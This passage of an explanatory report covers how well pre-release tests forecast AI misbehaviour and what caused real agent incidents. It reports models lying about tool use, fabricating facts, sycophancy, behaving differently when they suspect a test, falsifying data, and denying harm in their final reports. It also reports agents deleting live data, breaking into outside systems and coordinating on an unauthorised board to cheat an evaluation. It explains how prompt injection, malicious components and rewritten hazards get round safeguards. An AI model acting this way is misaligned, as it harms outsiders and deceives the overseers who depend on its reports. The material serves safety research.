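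Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, and it didn't. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It won in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. These examples show both its successes and its failures:

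| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while someone relying on the old rate would have missed it. But the simulation also implied that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can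 rely on the current method.

The simulation forecast rates modestly better than the challenging prompts did, with an advantage in six of nine categories. The researchers converted prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. In non-violent wrongdoing, one of the six, GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt, so the line forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a better conversion might have produced more accurate forecasts from the same prompts.

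The researchers also corrected an error in the prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating this result as confirmed. Their original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't match the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the simulation. The messages and the model were the same, so any large difference from the real rate of misbehavior had to come from the simulation.

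This mismatch caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main reason was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. Web searches are harder to reproduce because the results change from day to day. If the fix works, later forecasts should be more accurate, but the study includes no release on which to test this.

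For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release, which may explain some of this variation. The researchers checked the forecasts for GPT-5.4 against the second and third weeks after its release. A forecast that is right for that period could be wrong two months later.

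Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in real sessions and in simulations of the same model. But the researchers didn't report testing a forecast for a new agent against real use.

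The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and it was fairly common, so this success is weak evidence that the audit would notice something rarer or subtler.

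### What the comparison leaves out

The challenging prompts are a weak stand-in for adversarial testing because they come from past failures, many perhaps involving users with no hostile intent, and nobody optimised them against the new model. The 54% therefore doesn't show how well a determined attack on GPT-5.4 would have predicted the outcomes. Those outcomes can also include adversarial failures as well as natural-condition ones. Helping with a crime, for instance, counts as misbehaviour whether the user simply asked or used a jailbreak.

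The study counts replies graded as misbehaviour and does not measure the harm they cause. An invented search result counts as one flagged reply whether the user ignores it or makes a bad medical decision because of it. The forecast and the outcome also depend on the same grader. If the grader misses a certain kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will still look accurate. Some of the grading relies on the model's written reasoning, so the forecast and observed rates could both fall if a model stopped revealing its intentions there, even if its behaviour did not improve.

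The sample left out business customers, outside software that uses OpenAI's models, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. OpenAI estimates that the sample also can't be used to detect behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it is of little use for studying the worst incidents.

All the researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the method looking good. They still published the failed comparison with the old rate, along with corrections that weakened their results. But outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private.

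### Models that recognise tests

A test of ordinary behaviour is misleading if the model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

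The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. Such a test checks whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They found these remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

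According to OpenAI, current models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. A low failure rate in a test that the model can recognise could mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, had this problem with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo experiment, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it was set to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

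Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets on the internet that were outside its task. It often reasoned that its environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the exercises overstate how often it would do so in a real environment. However, the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing damage.

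Models can still suspect a test when it replays real work. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

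### Public conversations and outside checks

Anyone can try a version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three of their models answer 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

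*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat is poorly suited to these categories because two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and few involve tools.

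Fifteen models from four companies each answered 10,000 WildChat messages, and an OpenAI model flagged replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to draw out behaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods ranked the same model as better in 53 of 55 pairs.

A random sample of everyday chat, some of it just a single greeting, had therefore ranked the models almost exactly as deliberately difficult scenarios did. If that result holds generally, someone choosing between models could use whichever test is cheaper. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Models with more everyday lapses may also be more prone to serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as making things up, in which case neither ranking would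 be much help in predicting rare and serious ones. The two sets of scores also followed similar trends over time, so the agreement may partly reflect general progress from older models to newer ones.

Little evidence from real use supports either ranking, because the other companies' misbehaviour rates are private. Using an OpenAI model as the judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same order, but it was an OpenAI model too.

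No one seems to have independently replicated the forecasting study. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before release. The bank could run 100 simulations in under ten minutes, and they caught faults such as failed tool calls. Nubank uses the simulations to choose which versions to try with real customers, and relies on the live results for the final decision. This supports using simulation to find faults, but it doesn't test forecasts of how often they occur.

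### What a clean result proves

Companies often report that attackers tried a set of prompts and the model resisted them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model is either risky or acceptable, and each independent trial draws out a harmful reply with probability q₁ if it is risky and q₀ if it is acceptable. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the model is risky are multiplied by

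[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a risky model would fail on 1% of them and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a result with no failures multiplies the odds that a model is risky by about 0.07. Even a single failure would be reassuring, because the risky model would average about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no failures multiplies the odds by only 0.77. In OpenAI's study, 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were rarer than one in 1,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use.

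An attacker's attempts can reveal much more than a fixed list of prompts, but only if they succeed more often against risky models than against acceptable ones. If an expert's attacks break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is risky by nine. Learning as much from fixed prompts at the 0.1% rate would take about 4,400 of them. If the expert instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5.

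Kaur's figures are hypothetical, but they show why a high attack success rate on dangerous models doesn't make a test informative. Testers would also need to know how often the attack works on models that are acceptable in practice. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report even the first rate, which they could measure on a model known to be dangerous.

Counting trials correctly also matters. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. Similar prompts also provide less information than different ones. If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten related prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. In one published test, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses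 to each prompt, but the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a number that would be closer to what users experience.

None of this evidence connects tests to ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of attack prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the attack prompts scored 0.19 with each other and about 0.055 with the real messages. A model could pass every attack prompt and still fail often on messages unlike them. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble them.

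### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

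OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update. Results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but no test before release measured sycophancy. The company's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, not on whether the model was too agreeable to everyone else.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Their inputs were as realistic as a test's can be, but the company was measuring their approval. Approval was also part of the problem, because OpenAI had recently begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Testing on a representative sample can't reveal a failure if the test scores that failure as a success.

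The only warning came from expert testers who had talked to the model freely, some of whom said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good scores, and later called that the wrong decision. The testers were neither attacking the model nor sampling its ordinary use, and in this case their impressions were a better guide than any measurement. This one case doesn't show how often such impressions are false alarms.

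A simulation would also have used realistic conversations, but it would have revealed the problem only if OpenAI had built a grader for sycophancy or the audit had found it without looking for it specifically. The nearest category in the later study is probably emotional reliance, for which the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of three. The update was clearly a natural-condition failure, but it may not count as an incident, because OpenAI's account describes risks to users' mental health but no specific injury.

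Failures in use can also lead to better tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company built adversarial tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that tests based on past failures can predict later behaviour, even though the challenging prompts predicted it poorly. But OpenAI published no figures, and it added new monitoring around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the test results alone would have predicted.

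## What has caused incidents with AI agents

A chatbot's bad reply usually does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can delete files, send money or publish private data directly. By late 2026, agents had caused such harm often enough for researchers to compare the causes. Wang and colleagues, who recreated the Replit database deletion, began by collecting 253 reports of agents that caused harm or were successfully attacked, all first published between January 2025 and October 2026. Many of the reports describe attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products without harming anyone.

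Language models did most of the collecting and checking. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account, and confirmed 168 reports as they stood and 76 after a correction. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. For instance, according to a headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Of the 244 verified reports, the researchers kept the 199 that they could test without training a model and in which the agent's own choice of action caused the harm. They therefore excluded misuse, in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

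### Attacks in research, accidents in use

Two models from different companies labelled each report by its cause and by whether there was an attacker, and a third model settled their disagreements. The cases with real-world harm looked very different from the ones that researchers had demonstrated:

| | Real-world harm | Attacks demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 72 | 89 |
| With an attacker | 10 | 88 |
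| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

The other 38 reports came from AI companies' own evaluations (28) and from accounts of attack campaigns (10).

One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen reports and agreed with the attacker and cause labels in all of them. When a model relabelled the 72 real-world cases without access to the first labels, its attacker label differed in six. Even if all six had an attacker not recorded in the first labels, 56 of the 72 would still have had none.

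In 23 of the 72 cases, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, folder or payment amount. In 21, it took a drastic step that a person would normally have to approve. Another 10 agents went beyond their task, and seven broke an explicit instruction. In one case, the assistant OpenClaw shortened its record of a long conversation, lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and deleted more than 200 emails.

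The demonstrations were also a poor predictor of the kind of harm in real cases. Prompt injection leaked data in 44 of the 76 demonstrations, but only 10 of the 72 real cases involved leaks, while 32 involved lost data. However, a demonstration can prevent the incident it predicts if the vendor fixes the weakness before a criminal uses it.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A report can blame the wrong cause, so Wang and colleagues tested the reports with experiments. They call the part of the environment that a report blames the hazard, and they measure

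effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

where the harm rate is the share of sessions that end in harm.

In the Replit replication, the hazard is that the tests share a database with the live site. In the control, the tests use a temporary database instead. The agent's instructions include a code freeze, and a file in the project contains a note that the database is shared. Before testing any model, the researchers ran a script of reckless actions in both versions, and it destroyed live records only where the database was shared.

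After each session, ordinary code checks whether the records are still there. The researchers didn't rely on the agents' own accounts, which can be unreliable. Across all the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

About half of the sessions with the shared database ended in harm and no control session did, so the hazard's average effect was about 50 percentage points. But the effect varied widely between the five models tested. GPT-5.6-luna didn't destroy the records in any of its 6 original sessions or 60 repeats, GPT-5.6-sol didn't in any of 3 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 1 of 3. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet also asked for permission when the researchers ran them in the commercial coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code, and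 no records were lost.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents this way. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards caused the harm, although seven of the replications that reproduced the harm had imperfect controls.

The researchers eventually reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but the five current models caused it in only about half. In 23 of the rest, only older or weaker models caused the harm. One of these replicated a cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. Another 16 produced the harm only after the researchers gave the agent more time or added a detail missing from the first version. A past incident is therefore an imperfect guide to what a newer model will do in the same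 situation.

### Comparing attacks with ordinary hazards

The replications also allow a comparison between attacks and ordinary hazards for the same five models. A malicious component is a tool, package or extension whose author built it to do harm or changed it after the user approved it.

| Sessions with harm | No attacker | All attacks | Prompt injection | Malicious components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
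| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

Prompt injection caused less harm than ordinary hazards with all five models, though by only one point with DeepSeek. Attacks overall, however, caused more harm than ordinary hazards with three of them. An agent that resists prompt injection may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks. Sonnet resisted prompt injection in all 138 sessions but caused harm in 62% of sessions with a malicious component.

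Malicious components are dangerous because the user asks for them, so an agent can cause harm just by installing a requested extension and following its setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran one malicious installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. However, the high rates partly reflect how the researchers counted harm. In two replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so an agent that sends any mail counts as having caused harm.

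The low rates for prompt injection may also be misleading. Twelve of the replications used published exploits against real products, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of those 180 sessions. The planted text usually reached the model, which didn't act on it. When the researchers later tried eight of the exploits on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, five still worked. Current models have become better at resisting known attacks, but tests that only reuse existing attacks are weak evidence of how models will handle new ones, as Carlini and colleagues warned about image classifiers.

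When the five models are compared in pairs, the scores with and without an attacker favour the same model in seven of the ten pairs, whereas chance would give five on average. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol both did better than Sonnet against ordinary hazards and worse against attacks. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness go together, because there were only five models and most replications had only three sessions per model.

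These figures describe what happens once an agent encounters a hazard, not how often incidents occur. Wang and colleagues also chose the hazards from events that had already gone wrong. If an agent encounters shared databases a hundred times as often as malicious extensions, databases could cause most of its incidents even though malicious extensions are more dangerous per encounter.

### A registry with a different balance

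The Agent Incident Registry gives much more weight to attacks. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate reports, merged duplicates, and sorted the remaining 487 records by how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a weakness, or research demonstration | 285 | 5 |

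Half of the 184 records with real harm describe attacks or attempted attacks, and 47% describe failures without an adversary. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 86% of the cases with real harm had no attacker.

The balance hardly changes if we count only records in which a generative AI system took the harmful action itself. Of the 81 such records with real harm, 44 describe attacks or attempted attacks and 34 describe failures without an adversary. The full registry also includes attacks on AI systems, people who acted on bad AI advice, and some driverless vehicles, which might account for part of the difference.

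The two sources also count attacks differently. The registry lists misuse among its possible triggers, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded agents with malicious owners and counted the 10 attack campaigns separately from the 72 cases of real harm. If all 10 campaigns harmed someone, including them would lower the share of cases without an attacker from 86% to 76%. The registry covers 2022 to early September 2026, while most of Wang and colleagues' reports without an attacker date from 2026. These differences may not explain the whole gap.

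Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they declare as a conflict of interest. A second person checked all their labels but could see the first person's choices, so it is unclear how often two people working independently would agree. Neither collection is a safe basis for estimating what share of the harm attacks cause, especially as both depend on what people report. But both show that demonstrated attacks are not representative of the events that have harmed people, and that failures without an attacker are too common for testers to ignore.

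### Break-ins during companies' own tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during internal runs. What their operators wanted was very different from what the agents did:

| Agent | What its operators wanted | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Many OpenAI agents, July | Solve hacking exercises in a closed environment | Broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
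| OpenAI agent, June | Research medical spending | Broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find hidden data on a fictional company's machine | Attacked a real company with the same name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find hidden data in another exercise | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems |
| Anthropic research model | Find hidden data in another exercise | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped |
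| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Find hidden data in another exercise | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion "end to end" and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it describes their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises.

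*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it. In eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, Hugging Face calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the solutions.

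This was a natural-condition failure for OpenAI's agents, because nobody had chosen or altered their inputs to make them leave the test, though Hugging Face had good reason to treat it as an attack. Messages from other agents seem to have led some of them to join in. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that outside systems were beyond the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it". The effect resembles prompt injection, but no attacker had planted the messages.

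The Medicare breach began with a more ordinary task, when an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When that failed, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government's account, described in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), also mentions public and non-public files.

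Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident too, and the five models entered the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. But they used a sign-in saved in the browser, while the real agent exploited a flaw in the server. The replication therefore shows that current models will readily go beyond a research task when access is easy, but not that they would find such a flaw.

### Bad settings or bad models

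Anthropic's four cases all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It argued that a model told it was in a simulation would take real systems for part of the exercise.

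In September, after more experiments, Anthropic changed its explanation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 had even described its target as a real company. It attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

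The research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic first reported this as an encouraging sign, but when its researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack. A single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of how often a model will behave that way.

Neither company's usual tests predicted these events. Anthropic writes that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, a test that exposed the problem was feasible, but the company built it only after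 the event.

OpenAI had more direct warnings. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to the company that its agents had first crossed its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The evaluations continued each time. These earlier failures were very similar to the July intrusion, so they predicted it better than any published test score did.

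### Whether a test run counts as use

These runs affected real organisations that had not agreed to take part, so it would be odd to leave them out of a count of incidents, even though a company's test with no customers isn't deployment in the usual sense. Using them to forecast incidents among customers is more problematic.

Most of these agents had instructions to hack something, and they ran without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. The Medicare breach is more relevant to ordinary use because many customers might ask an agent to research medical spending, though their agents would have more safeguards.

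Anthropic published a count of exposures, which is rare for agent incidents. Its first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or one in 23,500. The true rate is probably higher, because the review missed the set of runs that contained the fourth case. At the observed rate, a sample of 10,000 runs would contain no break-ins about two times in three if they were randomly distributed, but they were not, since four of the six came from the same exercise.

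Wang and colleagues put most company evaluations in a separate group, but their 72 cases of real-world harm still include 10 in which an agent escaped its confines. Leaving out those 10 would barely change their main result, since at least 52 of the other 62 cases had no attacker. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more company incidents and rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

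### Permissions as a predictor

In many of these cases, the agent could do harm because of what it had access to. This suggests that an agent's permissions and surroundings might predict incidents better than any test of the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is consistent with this view. It treats an agent's mistakes as the most immediate cause of an incident, but traces them to how developers built the agent and to the setting it works in, including tools it doesn't need.

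Differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between types of cause 18%, and differences between models 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and no model did in 51.

However, these percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. They compared 108 very different situations but only five recent models. Including the older models that repeated another 23 incidents would have made the choice of model look more important. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five. Each replication also has its own task as well as its own permissions, so the 75% doesn't measure the effect of permissions alone.

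Tests of safeguards provide more specific evidence. The researchers added defences to 62 replications. In 25 of these, they also tested a rewritten hazard designed to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models:

| Defence | Sessions with harm | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings or labels in the model's instructions | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Limits on tools, such as spending caps and blocked commands | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
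| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Asking the user to confirm | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Whether an agent had to ask for confirmation therefore predicted the outcome better than which model it used. But the user in these sessions was a program that always approved only what the task required. Real people get distracted, like Uber's safety driver in Tempe, or give the wrong answer, like the remote assistant who sent a Waymo past a school bus. Requiring confirmation can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 when it had to ask, although the other four models did at least as well with confirmation as without it.

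Limits on tools worked well until the researchers changed the form of the harmful action. In one case, a rule blocked the agent from fetching data at listed addresses. When the data was at an unlisted address, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. So even someone who judges an agent by its permissions needs adversarial tests of both the safeguards and the model.

Changing the information an agent receives can also prevent harm. The researchers retested each model on 7 to 11 replications where it had caused harm in at least 85% of sessions, this time adding a note after each tool's output. A note unrelated to the hazard made little difference. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database, reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Sonnet. Repeating the rule in the user's message still left harm in 67% to 80% of sessions.

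These results suggest that Sonnet mostly failed because it hadn't identified the danger. Other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions with the same warning. When the researchers replayed DeepSeek's harmful steps, it repeated nearly half of them even with a warning immediately beforehand. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal once the models have been warned. Whoever writes the warning also has to know about the hazard in advance, and that knowledge was often missing.

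The Hugging Face case raises the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues recreated its first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In another version with different instructions, 39 of 50 agents posted despite a rule against messaging other agents, so removing the board would have been more reliable than forbidding its use.

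Training may also matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when their proper tools didn't work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. But the great majority of the runs it reviewed ended without a break-in, so possible internet access was a poor predictor of which runs would go wrong.

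An agent's permissions are most useful for predicting severity, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however badly it fails. They don't help a buyer choose between two models for the same job, since both would have the same access. They can also understate what a skilled agent can do. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to get access that nobody had given them to Hugging Face and to the Medicare server's internal files, so a list of their official permissions would have left out both targets.

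## Whether attacks are rare or only under-recorded, and whether that will last

Wang and colleagues found an attacker behind only 10 of the 72 cases in which agents did real harm. Perhaps few people attack agents, or most attacks fail, or most successful attacks never become public. The number of attacks on record depends on all three:

recorded attacks = attempts × success rate × share recorded

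Very different situations can therefore produce the same count:

| Invented figures | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Good defences | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Poor records | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 0.25% | 10 |

If few people attack agents, logs of what agents read will contain hardly any planted instructions. If defences are good, the logs will contain many planted instructions that the agents ignored. If records are poor, a thorough search will find thefts that nobody reported.

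The reason few attacks are recorded also affects what to expect next. If few people attempt them, the danger is that criminals take an interest, and if defences are good, the danger is that someone finds a way around them. If records are poor, attacks are already causing harm that goes unrecorded.

### Which incidents go missing

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps between a harmful event and its entry in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database's editors or software then have to find the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the steps, so if 80% of the remaining incidents pass each one, 26% reach the database, and if only half pass each one, fewer than 2%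 do.

Attacks are often harder to notice than accidents. The owner of a deleted database soon finds out, and may complain in public as Replit's customer did. A thief who copies data leaves the original in place, so the victim may never know. A company that discovers a breach may hide it to protect its reputation. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) say in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that many attacks on AI systems go unreported.

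Planting fake credentials can reveal theft that would otherwise go unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about 2 million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Dragos found evidence that attackers had compromised some providers and that others had mishandled customers' data. Ordinary customers would probably not have noticed. But these leaks came from the services that handle the prompts, so they aren't evidence that attackers often manipulate the models themselves.

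Failures that involve no attacker are under-recorded too. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for reports of AI scheming on the social network X, notes that many users won't recognise scheming or won't bother to report it. Professional developers may have to keep it confidential.

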